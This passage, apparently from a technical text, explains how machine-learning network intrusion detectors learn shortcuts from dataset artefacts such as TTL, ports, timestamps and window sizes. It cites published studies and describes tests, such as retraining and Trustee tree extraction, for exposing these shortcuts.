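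A gap between training and test accuracy is not always a reason to reject a model. A detector that scores 100% on its training data and 97% on its test data is more useful on traffic from the same source than one that scores 95% on both. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data.

Overfitting usually shrinks as the training set grows, because coincidences become rarer. Suppose a detector receives 80 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with attacks, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training looks for one that matches the labels, or their exact opposite, in all $n$ training flows. The chance that at least one does is

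$$1 - (1 - 2^{1-n})^{80},$$

which is 99% for five flows, 14% for ten and 0.015% for twenty. A shortcut feature matches the labels because of how somebody carried out the attack, so it still matches after a million flows. (More data would not rescue the table of identities either, because identities never recur. Most overfitting is less extreme.)

### When the shortcut gets the better score

In the two-feature example, both features are always right. Suppose instead that the mechanism feature is right for 95% of flows, because lost packets sometimes hide an unfinished request, and the shortcut is right for 99%. If the errors are independent and half the flows are attacks, 10,000 flows divide as follows.

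| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism right | 9,405 | 95 |
| Mechanism wrong | 495 | 5 |

The shortcut rule classifies 9,900 flows correctly and the mechanism rule 9,500. A rule that requires both features classifies about 9,700 correctly, as does a rule that accepts either. No combination of the two can beat the shortcut alone, because the shortcut is right 84% of the time when they disagree.

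This is a structural failure, because the data and the test do determine which model is best, and that model will fail when an attacker changes the timing. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studied a linear classifier in this situation, with both features on the same scale. Training used the logistic loss and ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Li proved that the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut is the more reliable feature in the training data, however large the penalty.

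More data of the same kind makes this failure more likely. Li gives a bound for a simpler procedure, which keeps whichever of the two single-feature rules makes fewer training errors. With the rates above, the probability that this procedure keeps the shortcut is at least 55% for 1,000 flows, 98% for 5,000 and 99.97% for 10,000. The bound is conservative, so the true probabilities are higher.

Relying on the shortcut does not always do harm. If the tool's timing is still right for 97% of flows on another network, the shortcut rule is still more accurate there than the mechanism rule. Below 95%, it is less accurate than the mechanism rule, and below 50% it is worse than guessing. Li also proved that if the mechanism feature is always right and the shortcut only usually right, the classifier gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to cause an error.

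D'Amour and colleagues cite a medical example of structural failure, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the photographs. The most accurate model on those photographs therefore had to use the ink, although the ink would be absent if doctors used the model to help make the diagnosis.

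Removing the suspected shortcut can help tell the two faults apart. A detector without the shortcut loses four percentage points on the i.i.d. test in the version with noisy features, but nothing in the original two-feature example. However, an unchanged score does not prove that the remaining features are sound. The VPN detector scored the same after researchers altered three suspicious bytes, yet it still relied on other artefacts.

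### Leakage, wrong labels and distribution shift

Leakage occurs when training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as examples from the test set. Arp and colleagues call it data snooping and found it in 57% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. In malware detection, researchers commonly introduce it by mixing old and new samples before splitting them, so the detector trains on programs that appeared later than some in the test set. Leakage makes the test score too high even as an estimate of performance on more data from the same source, whereas underspecification alone does not bias that estimate.

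The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector scores only about 98%, so the test understates its quality. Systematic errors can make the test overstate a detector's quality. If the labels mark every connection from an attacker's machine as an attack, including failed attempts, the training and test data contain the same mistake, and a detector that reproduces it scores higher than one that classifies those connections correctly. Arp and colleagues found inaccurate labels in 10% of the papers.

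They found spurious correlations, their term for artefacts that create shortcuts, in 20%. This is probably an underestimate, because a reviewer can spot a faulty split from a paper's description of its method, while an artefact may be visible only in the data.

Ordinary distribution shift is a change in the traffic that makes even a sensible rule less accurate. For example, a busier network might lose more packets, so the mechanism feature is right for 85% of flows instead of 95%. All detectors that use the feature get worse together, so choosing a different one among them would not have helped. Underspecification and structural failure exist before the traffic changes, even if nobody notices them until then.

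| Fault | Does the i.i.d. test show it? | Does more of the same data help? | Does regularisation help? | Do retrained models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes, as a gap below the training score | Usually | Usually | Often, even on i.i.d. test data |
| Underspecification | No | No | Only if the penalty favours the mechanism | Yes, on a suitable stress test |
| Structural failure | No, the faulty model scores highest | No, the failure becomes more certain | Rarely | Little, because they share the shortcut |
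| Leakage | No, the score is too high | No, if the new data leaks in the same way | No, the test stays unreliable | Not a useful sign |
| Wrong labels | Random errors lower the score, but systematic ones stay hidden | With random errors | With random errors | Somewhat, with random errors |
| Distribution shift | No | No, it takes data from the new conditions | Not reliably | Not necessarily |

These are typical patterns, and a real detector may have several of these faults at once. The entries on regularisation and retraining need some explanation.

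### Why regularisation can favour a shortcut

Regularisation is a group of techniques for limiting overfitting, usually by favouring simpler functions. It discourages memorisation because a function that stores many exceptions is complicated. But when several simple rules fit the data perfectly, regularisation may favour the shortcut.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) illustrates this with networks of points and lines. Each positive training example is a ring with two marked points directly opposite each other. Each negative example is two separate rings with one marked point on each. A model is supposed to learn whether the points are opposite, but it could instead check whether a path connects them. That simpler rule is correct for every training example but wrong for a ring whose marked points are next to each other.

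*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that regularisation can improve out-of-distribution performance if it penalises shortcuts more than it penalises the intended solution, and hypothesises that ordinary training tends to have this effect. This hypothesis seems doubtful for the slow denial-of-service attack, because a detector can recognise a tool's timing with one threshold but may need several flow features to infer that requests are unfinished.

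Ridge regularisation gives a single solution in the two-feature example, but not a good one. The two features are equal in every training flow, so the penalty is smallest when both have the same weight $w$. With an unpenalised constant $b$, the scores are as follows.

| Flow | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary benign flow (0, 0) | $b$ |
| Altered attack (1, 0) | $w + b$ |
| Harmless flow with the tool's timing (0, 1) | $w + b$ |
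| Ordinary attack (1, 1) | $2w + b$ |

An altered attack gets the same score as a benign flow with the tool's timing, exactly halfway between the scores of the two kinds of flow in the training data. If benign flows outnumber attacks, as they usually do, fitting the logistic loss lowers $b$ until this midpoint is below zero. The detector then raises an alarm only when both features are present, so it misses every altered attack. Retraining always gives the same detector, because the penalised loss has a single minimum.

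### When retrained models agree

Agreement between retrained models is weak evidence that the data determines the right rule. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained all relied on one simple but noisy feature, so they misclassified the same examples. When all the features were equally simple, networks with different random starting weights learned different features, and combining the networks improved accuracy. The networks disagreed less when one feature was much easier to learn than the others.

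In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues describe an "underspecification gap" between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to behave as desired. They penalize models for relying on the same features because, they note, different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) likewise call datasets themselves underspecified. They trained a network with several outputs, each of which had to fit the labelled data while its predictions differed from the others' on unlabelled data from the new conditions. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the decision boundaries of 20 outputs together covered the range of straight lines consistent with the data. Ordinary training would have returned one of those lines. This method can reveal ambiguity that retraining misses, but only if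 the unlabelled data includes cases on which the rules that fit the labelled data differ. Lee and colleagues point out that the outputs will not diverge if only one function fits the training data.

### How near-copies hide overfitting

The i.i.d. test reveals overfitting only if the test examples are not near-copies of training examples. Suppose the lookup detector ignores identities and compares the other features of each flow. If a test flow has a near-copy in the training data, the detector returns that copy's label, and otherwise it guesses. With 75% of the data in training, its expected score depends on how many near-copies each flow has in the dataset.

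| Nearly identical flows in each group | Expected i.i.d. test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no copies) | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 99.2% |
| 11 | Over 99.99% |

The detector has learned nothing general about attacks in any of these cases. Dive into Deep Learning makes a similar point about a student who memorises the answers to old exams. If the new exam reuses the old questions, this student gets 100% and beats one who has learned the subject well enough to get 90%. A developer who chose between detectors by their scores on near-copies could keep the one that memorised.

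Datasets whose attacks all share one signature can hide both underspecification and overfitting. Several rules fit the shared pattern, and near-copies of training flows in the test set conceal memorisation of individual flows. A score of 0.99 on such data therefore does not show whether a detector learned the mechanism, learned a shortcut or memorised the training examples.

### Competing uses of the terms

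Researchers use "underspecification" and "overfitting" in ways that make these differences unclear. D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" to describe pipelines and treat structural failure as a separate problem.

Jacobs and colleagues cite that work but define underspecification as "the failure to specify a model in adequate detail". They apply the term to individual models and count a single example of shortcut learning, spurious correlation or out-of-distribution failure as proof. In the 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and other members of the same group use this broad sense again. They examined nine published networking models and concluded that all nine were underspecified, in each case because of how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used.

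The broad definition suits a network operator who has to decide whether to trust one detector. If the detector depends on an artefact, the operator should not rely on it, whatever another training run might have produced. But the definition also covers structural failure. In the version of the example with 95% and 99% reliability, one rule fits the data best, so nothing is underspecified in the ordinary sense.

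"Overfitting" is also used in a broad sense that includes shortcut learning. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google uses to detect employees who misuse their access. It is trained to distinguish real pairs of an employee's work context and an accessed resource from pairs that the researchers deliberately mismatched. The paper calls shortcut learning "a form of overfitting" to this objective.

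Kantchelian and colleagues give an example that is far from the usual meaning of overfitting. Suppose the employee's username is the only information about both the context and the access. The usernames match in a real pair and differ in a mismatched pair. A model that compares them separates the two kinds of pair almost perfectly, even with random weights and no training. Yet it rates every real access as completely normal, including malicious ones. An untrained model cannot have overfitted its training data, and it would separate the pairs just as well for new employees. The researchers are describing a mismatch between the training objective and the security task.

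### Which terms fit the Heartbleed result?

Jacobs and colleagues describe the Heartbleed forest as underspecified and also say it "overfits". Their experiment, in which one random forest missed 1,000 altered attacks, does not fully establish either claim in the narrower sense of each term.

The 1,000 attacks show that this forest failed consistently, but they provide no information about other forests. If half of all forests trained the same way could detect the new attacks, the researchers would still have had an even chance of testing one that could not. If they had trained 20 forests and all had missed the attacks, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such forests would detect them.

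Retrained forests might well agree with each other even when individual retrained trees do not. In the invented example where six features separate Heartbleed and only one survives the change, about one in six trees would use the surviving feature, so individual trees would disagree. A forest of 100 trees would give Heartbleed about 17 votes, give or take four, and changing the random seed would almost never bring that above 50. Comparing retrained trees would therefore reveal underspecification and comparing retrained forests would not, even though the data was equally ambiguous in both cases.

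The real Heartbleed data was also ambiguous. A rule based only on the server's largest packet would have fitted the original flows almost perfectly and still detected the new attacks. A classifier could therefore have achieved a high i.i.d. score without relying on a feature that the change would break, so the failure was probably not structural, at least for this change.

Overfitting is harder to rule out, because the few Heartbleed flows in the i.i.d. test were probably pieces of a connection that was also in the training data. A fresh recording of the attack with the original settings would help show whether the forest overfitted. If the forest missed those attacks too, it had probably memorised details of one recording. If it detected them, it had learned a pattern that works with the original settings but fails when somebody closes the connection early.

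From here on, "overfitting" means only that a model does better on its training data than on genuinely new data from the same source. "Underspecified" has D'Amour and colleagues' narrower meaning and describes only pipelines. If several rules fit the data but training always returns the same shortcut, the data is ambiguous and the failure is shortcut learning. By these definitions, the Heartbleed experiment shows a failure on ambiguous data but does not establish whether the pipeline was underspecified.

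The narrower terms are useful because the faults need different remedies. A developer with an underspecified pipeline can train several models and use a stress test to choose among them. If every training run produces a model that relies on the same shortcut, choosing among them won't remove it, and the developer has to change the data, the features or the training method.

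## Features that identify the test network instead of the attack

Some shortcut features come from the test network itself, not from the way a dataset's makers carried out each attack, and would remain even if the makers had varied every attack. In most laboratory datasets, some machines only attack and others only produce harmless traffic. Any difference between the two groups, such as their operating systems or their place in the network, then predicts the label. The recording schedule can also predict the label. If a team runs its port scans on a single afternoon, the time of day predicts port scans.

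### Time-to-live

Every internet packet carries a number called a time-to-live (TTL). The sender's operating system sets the starting value, and each router along the way subtracts one and discards the packet if the result is zero, which prevents lost packets from circulating forever. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives the common starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac computers, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 126 therefore probably came from a Windows machine two routers away. The TTL is irrelevant to whether a packet is part of an attack, unless the attackers and ordinary users in a dataset have different systems or are at different distances.

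Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the simulated traffic in a military test set with real traffic from a university server. They found signs of artefacts that could help a detector recognise attacks. One artefact, described in KDnuggets (2007), was that all the malicious packets had a TTL of 126 or 253, while almost all the benign ones had 127 or 254. Packets that start with TTLs of 128 and 255 would have the malicious values after two routers and the benign values after one.

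### A detector that used two bits of the TTL

A modern example involves nPrint, which *New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (2020) introduced to replace features chosen by experts. nPrint turns each bit of a packet's headers into a feature with the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the packet lacks that bit. A companion system, nPrintML, passes these features to a program that trains more than 50 models of six types and combines the best. The nPrintML intrusion detector used 896 bits from each of the first five packets in a flow, for a total of 4,480 features.

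Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the detector on CIC-IDS-2017 and got an F1 of 0.999. They then used Trustee to extract a decision tree that imitated the detector, and found that the tree's top splits were on bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field. All the attacks came from machines outside the victim network, while the benign traffic came from machines inside it. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, with a starting TTL of 64, and the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows 8.1, with a starting TTL of 128.

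So few bits are enough because of how these numbers are written in binary. Suppose the recording equipment is inside the victim network and the attackers are one router away.

| Sender | Recorded TTL | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linux machine inside | 64 | 01000000 |
| Windows machine inside | 128 | 10000000 |
| Linux machine outside | 63 | 00111111 |
| Windows machine outside | 127 | 01111111 |

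The third bit is 0 for both inside machines and 1 for both outside machines, and it would still be 1 if the attackers were up to 32 routers away. Among the outside machines, the second bit distinguishes Windows from Linux. Two bits therefore identify the distributed denial-of-service traffic. (Jacobs and colleagues misprint the binary forms of 64 and 128, but they name the same two bits.)

To find out how much the detector depended on the TTL, the researchers replaced the TTL bits and other influential bits with −1 and retrained the model. They repeated this until only bits from the TCP options remained, which are optional connection settings that vary between operating systems. The F1 score was still 0.990.

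*New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* showed that models trained on nPrint features could identify operating systems with near-perfect precision and recall. The test used traffic from CIC-IDS-2017, including traffic from the Kali Linux machine that launched most of the dataset's attacks. A detector can therefore flag most of these attacks by recognising the machine, without learning how any of them works.

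### The same detector on a campus network

Jacobs and colleagues next tried the original detector on real traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. They recorded about 12 hours of it in front of the campus firewall and labelled it with Suricata, an established intrusion detection system. The test set contained 1,344 flows that Suricata had flagged as denial-of-service attempts, 1,366 port scans sampled from about nine million, and 1,337 flows that had raised no alert.

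| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| Benign | 0.806 | 0.653 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

Random guessing among three equally common classes would give an average recall of about 0.33, slightly higher than the detector's. Some of the labels may be wrong, because Suricata can miss attacks and raise false alarms, but wrong labels are unlikely to explain why the detector missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The TTL's contribution to the failure is harder to estimate, because the campus differed from the laboratory in its users, services and attackers as well as in its routing.

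The detector did catch about 195 port scans, which surprised Jacobs and colleagues. The extracted tree identified a port scan by checking whether a bit in the second packet was −1, which meant there was no second packet. Most scans in nPrintML's training data consisted of a single packet requesting a connection. On campus, most scans had a second packet, which cancels the request so that the target does not activate its defences against floods of unfinished connections. The scans that the detector caught were presumably the ones without this packet.

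### Protocol and TTL in UNSW-NB15

The attack traffic in UNSW-NB15 came from a hardware traffic generator. Flood and colleagues found that the TTL and the transport protocol alone separated attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. In the "exploits" class, for example, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from those that received benign traffic. The balance between TCP and UDP also differed between attacks and benign flows.

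Such artefacts can also distort research on evading detectors. AJSMA calculates small changes to an attack's features that make a neural network classify it as benign. Flood and colleagues compared it with a much cruder approach, which used no information about the model and made every attack flow look like UDP traffic with a benign TTL. AJSMA's success rate was 100% against the neural network for which it had calculated the changes, 79% on average against other neural networks and 17% against a decision tree. The cruder approach succeeded every time against all of them. AJSMA may still be the better method in general, but experiments on this dataset cannot establish that.

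Removing the TTL does not solve the problem. Atif and Ali trained a boosted-tree model on a version of UNSW-NB15 without it and tested the model on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS-2017. Its F1 score was 0.997 on held-out data from the first network and 0.05 on the second, where it missed about 97% of the attacks. The two datasets have almost no attack types in common, so even a model that did not rely on artefacts might have done badly.

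### Destination port

The destination port is a number that shows which service a connection is for, such as 22 for remote login or 80 for unencrypted web pages. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained small random forests to detect attacks using only this number. They gave both classes equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

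| Dataset | Accuracy with destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD (supplied test set) | 75.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX 2012 | 66.3% |

NSL-KDD has no port field, so its result uses an equivalent field that names the service. D'hooge and colleagues summarise the range as 70 to 100%, but ISCX 2012 falls below 70%, as do some individual attack classes, including one set of infiltration attacks at 55%.

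These scores depend heavily on what the simulated users were doing. The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 targeted a web server. The forest caught all of them and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the benign flows set aside as an extra check, so its accuracy with equal numbers of attack and benign flows was about $(100 + 88.9)/2 \approx 94.5\%$. A rule that flagged every flow to port 80 would get the same result if 11.1% of the benign flows went to that port.

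In CIC-DoS2017, which also consists of attacks on web servers, the forest again caught every attack, but more of the simulated users were browsing the web, and it flagged 57% of the extra benign flows. Its accuracy was 71.6%. If the dataset's makers had included benign and attack traffic in equal proportions on every port, the forest could not have used the port to tell them apart.

Port scans create the opposite pattern, with attacks spread over many ports and benign traffic concentrated on a few. Trying many ports is how a scan works, so the port is arguably a mechanism feature here. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.9997 for recognising scans in the Kitsune dataset from source and destination ports alone. The same two features gave an average F1 of 0.39 for distinguishing all the attack types.

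Each flow has only one destination port, so a detector that classifies flows one at a time cannot detect that a machine is trying many ports. It can only learn which port numbers the simulated users rarely contacted. The number of different ports that one machine contacts within a minute would more closely reflect how the attack works.

D'hooge and colleagues list nearly 30 published papers whose models included the port, the service or other identifying fields. In one of these papers, which has 169 citations, automatic feature selection picked the destination port as one of the best features. This is expected of a procedure that ranks features by how well they predict the label.

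Papers still differ on whether to keep the destination port as a feature. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) ranks it among the three most important features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attributes this to known attack behaviour, such as password guessing on port 22. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment* (2026) also keeps the port when training on CIC-IDS-2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removes ports, addresses and timestamps before training on a corrected version of the same dataset.

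Port numbers can still be shortcuts when they are grouped into broad categories. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, replaced each port with one of four categories: none, below 1,024, 1,024 to 49,151, and higher. They trained four small models on traffic from one network of industrial devices. All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on held-out data from that network, but only 0.09 to 0.28 on two other networks with realistic proportions of attacks.

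The five most influential features in Hakim and colleagues' decision tree were all port categories. The top one, having no destination port, applied to 40.5% of attack traffic in the training network but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the other two. This difference probably explains much of the failure. Hakim and colleagues consider it a sufficient explanation, but the networks also differed in other ways, and one of the two new datasets lacked the TCP flags that the models used as features.

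### Addresses and other identifiers

Most researchers know to remove internet addresses, because a dataset's attackers and victims usually keep the same ones throughout. D'hooge and colleagues found that the source address alone was often enough to produce a perfect model. The source port is a less obvious identifier, since the operating system assigns it more or less arbitrarily, but it gave accuracies from 60% to over 90%.

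One possible reason is that operating systems choose source ports from different ranges. On the lead researcher's computers, the range was 32,768 to 60,999 on Linux and 1,025 to 65,535 on Windows. If all attackers used Linux, all ordinary users used Windows, and each system chose evenly from its range, about 56% of benign connections would have a source port that no attacker could have. A rule that treated those connections as benign and everything else as an attack would be 78% accurate on equal numbers of benign and attack connections.

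Other fields can identify a session even after researchers have removed the addresses. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (Kostas, Just and Lones, 2024) examines detectors that classify packets one at a time. All the packets in a session have the same pair of port numbers, and their identification numbers often increase by one from packet to packet. If a random split puts some of a session's packets in the training data and others in the test data, a model can recognise the session. A checksum, which detects transmission errors, can also help identify a machine if the addresses are included in the calculation.

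Kostas and colleagues trained decision trees on one identifying field at a time, using a dataset with separate recordings of each attack. Most fields predicted attacks better when the researchers mixed two recordings and split them at random than when they trained on the first and tested on the second. But the destination port worked well both ways for password guessing and web flooding. Testing on a separate recording therefore exposes fields that change between sessions, but not fields that stay the same because the attacks targeted the same service each time.

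### Initial window size

When two computers open a TCP connection, each announces its initial window size, which is how much data it is ready to receive before it sends an acknowledgement. This size usually depends on the operating system or the program, so it can identify the attacking machine or tool.

Flood and colleagues searched for single features that predict an attack suspiciously well. Their measure, HDF (short for "highly dependent feature"), is the best F1 score that a random forest reaches using only one feature.

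In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the client's initial window size gave a near-perfect F1 for Hulk, a tool that floods a web server with requests. In CIC-IDS-2017, the forest based on the same feature classified no Hulk flows correctly. Hulk floods servers the same way in both datasets, so the feature's success in the 2018 dataset must depend on how that dataset was made. Hulk still has an HDF of 1.0 in the 2017 dataset because another feature separates it perfectly.

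A high HDF is not proof of an artefact, because a single feature could identify an attack as a result of how the attack works. Some real datasets from other fields also have high values, including one at 0.98. But HDF averages about 0.96 across the 12 attack classes that Flood and colleagues could measure in CIC-IDS-2017, compared with 0.78 across their 12 comparison datasets. They also examined the best features individually and found few connections to the attacks.

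Atif and Ali's results also suggest that window sizes carry information about the network. When they removed packet lengths as well as the TTL, their model's F1 on the second network was still only 0.03. It rose to 0.81 after they also removed the largest window sizes and the server's TCP flags, while the score on the original network hardly changed. Because they removed the window sizes and flags together, the improvement may not be due to the window sizes. When they swapped the datasets, training on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and testing on UNSW-NB15, F1 was only 0.07 even without any of these features.

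### Timestamps

Dataset makers often use the attack schedule to label the traffic, so a timestamp can nearly duplicate the label. D'hooge and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 using only time fields, and at least 85% on the other datasets that had such fields. Kostas and colleagues found that one Kitsune recording of Mirai, a program that takes over household devices, can be classified perfectly with a single time threshold, because every packet before a certain moment was benign and every later one was an attack.

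CADE, a system for recognising when traffic differs from anything in its training data, shows how timestamps can affect published results. Its developers trained it on benign traffic and two of three attack types from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested whether it could identify the third as new, repeating the test for each attack type. They kept the timestamp as a feature. Each attack had taken place within a short period, so a new attack also had new timestamps.

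Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without timestamps, on both the original data and a version with corrected labels and flow features. The table gives the F1 score for identifying the new attack.

| New attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, remote login | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
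| Denial of service, Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

On the original data, removing the timestamp lowered the score for every attack, most of all for infiltration. On the corrected data, Flood and colleagues report that CADE scored above 0.99 for Hulk and infiltration even without timestamps, so their statement that performance was severely degraded in every setup except the original one does not hold for those two attacks.

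For these two attacks, the timestamp seems to have compensated for errors in the original data, such as benign flows labelled as infiltration. In the corrected data, other features were enough to identify both attacks, though some of these may also be artefacts. Only the detection of password guessing depended on the timestamp in both versions.

### A network where one machine made nearly all the attacks

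Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied several of these artefacts in a new dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. It contains 3.6 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices, with seven types of attack. A single machine produced 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the types. The exception is ARP spoofing, in which the attacker poses as another machine on the local network to intercept its traffic, so the flows appear to come from many different machines. Each type of attack was also recorded in its own period.

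Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. The full set had 75 features and no timestamps. For the second set, they removed the six features that identify machines, such as internet addresses. For the third, "behaviour only" set, they also removed ports and details of protocols and applications, which left 55 features such as packet sizes, durations and gaps between packets. The fourth set added six timestamps to those 55.

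They kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test data, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic, as a percentage, with the standard deviation across the three splits.

| Features | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 89.9 ± 6.4 |
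| Without machine identifiers | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 89.3 ± 6.5 |
| Behaviour only | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.4 ± 1.2 | 84.1 ± 13.0 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

Removing the machine identifiers made almost no difference, even though one machine had produced nearly all the attacks. Also removing the ports and application details raised scores, and Roy and Minu conclude that these features had made the models rely on the test network. The evidence is weak, because the largest rise was about four percentage points, while scores varied by six to eight points between divisions of the data. All four models improved, but they used the same three divisions, so their results are not independent.

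The effect of timestamps on the tree models is more convincing. Without timestamps, the boosted trees averaged 92.6 with a standard deviation of 8.2, so they did badly on at least one of the three data splits. With timestamps, they scored close to 99 on all three.

Trees can exploit timestamps because they can isolate a period with two comparisons, one for its start and one for its end. Within that period, they can use other features to separate attacks from benign traffic. A linear model adds a fixed multiple of the time to its score, so the effect can only rise or fall steadily. Suppose benign traffic was recorded on Monday and Wednesday, and attacks on Tuesday. Any weight that raises the score from Monday to Tuesday raises it further on Wednesday. The attack periods in this dataset were similarly scattered, and the linear model gained nothing from timestamps.

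Keeping whole recordings together did not prevent this, because the test recordings of an attack came from the same period as the training recordings. The boosted trees' recall for ARP spoofing rose from 36% to 99.5% with timestamps. The neural network did worse with timestamps, mostly because its recall for denial-of-service attacks fell to 73 ± 48%, which is consistent with two runs catching nearly all the attacks and the third catching fewer than 20%.

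To measure the effect of an ordinary random split, Roy and Minu retrained the boosted trees with flows from the same recording in both the training and test sets. Recall rose from 79.7% to 93.7% for the feature set without machine identifiers. It rose by 12.9 percentage points with all the features and 5.2 with behaviour only, but fell slightly with timestamps. With behaviour only, however, the share of alarms that were real attacks fell from 86.8% to 73.4% and the average F1 fell by nearly four points, so reporting only recall would have made the detector look better than it was.

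Detection also depended on context more for some attacks than for others. From behaviour alone, the boosted trees, random forest and neural network caught more than 99.8% of the denial-of-service attacks and port scans, but none of the four models caught any DNS beaconing, in which an infected device keeps in touch with its controller through small, regular requests to look up internet names. With all 75 features, every model except the linear one caught 27.8% of the beaconing flows.

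Roy and Minu attribute that 27.8% to memorising the attacker's address. This is plausible, but the behaviour-only set also lacks ports and application details, and they do not report the recall for beaconing with only the machine identifiers removed. A better-supported explanation for the zero recall is that a single beaconing flow looks like any other name lookup. The 1,611 beaconing flows were mixed with more than a million benign ones, and the regular timing of many requests is what distinguishes them. A detector that classifies each flow separately cannot use that timing, so once the identifying fields are removed, it has no feature of the attack itself to learn.

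## Tests that can reveal a shortcut

Addresses, ports and timestamps are easy to suspect as shortcuts. A constant response size is harder to notice in a list of 80 features, and the i.i.d. test cannot expose it. Developers therefore need other tests. They can retrain the model, examine the rule it learned, alter its inputs, or test it on data less similar to the training data. Each method finds some shortcuts and misses others.

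### Retraining with new random seeds

The simplest test is to retrain the detector with different random seeds and compare the copies on a stress test. If the results meet the three criteria of D'Amour and colleagues, the pipeline is underspecified, but the comparison does not show which feature is responsible.

The stress test has to include flows on which the possible rules disagree, and enough copies of the classifier that they are unlikely to all rely on the same shortcut. If one training run in ten avoids a shortcut, there is a 59% chance that five copies will all rely on it and a 12% chance that 20 will.

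If every run learns the same shortcut, the resulting models agree no matter how many are trained. A stress test may still show that they all fail, but only if the developer already suspected the right feature and built the test around it.

### Extracting a decision tree

Developers can also try to read the rule that a model has learned. They can do this easily with a small decision tree but not with a large neural network, so Jacobs and colleagues created Trustee, which builds a decision tree to imitate any classifier. Trustee needs only a dataset, usually the training data, and a way to get predictions from the classifier.

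1. It asks the classifier to label every example in the dataset, and uses these answers in place of the true labels.
2. It draws a random sample of the examples and splits the sample into a training part and a test part.
3. It fits a decision tree to the training part.
4. It finds the test examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and adds them to the dataset again with the classifier's answers. Later samples are then more likely to include them.
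5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. It prunes this tree to its top $k$ branches, ranked by how many examples each branch classifies.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 several times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

As a starting point, Jacobs and colleagues suggest samples of 30% of the data, 50 trees per round, ten rounds and ten branches.

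Fidelity measures how well the tree imitates the classifier. For a classification task, it is the F1 score of the tree's labels, computed with the classifier's labels as the ground truth. A tree that matches every label the classifier gives, including the wrong ones, has a fidelity of 1.

For the Heartbleed forest, re-adding the disagreements made the trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2 to 3%. Jacobs and colleagues also ran Trustee 50 times on this forest without the final comparison between trees. Most of the 50 trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of the inputs. An analyst who extracted only one tree could have gotten one of those few.

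If a tree needs only a few comparisons, and they involve features with no obvious connection to the task, the model may be using a shortcut, but an expert still has to decide whether it is. For example, Trustee found that one model relied on the TTL and the initial window size, but both are good evidence for that model's task, which was to identify operating systems.

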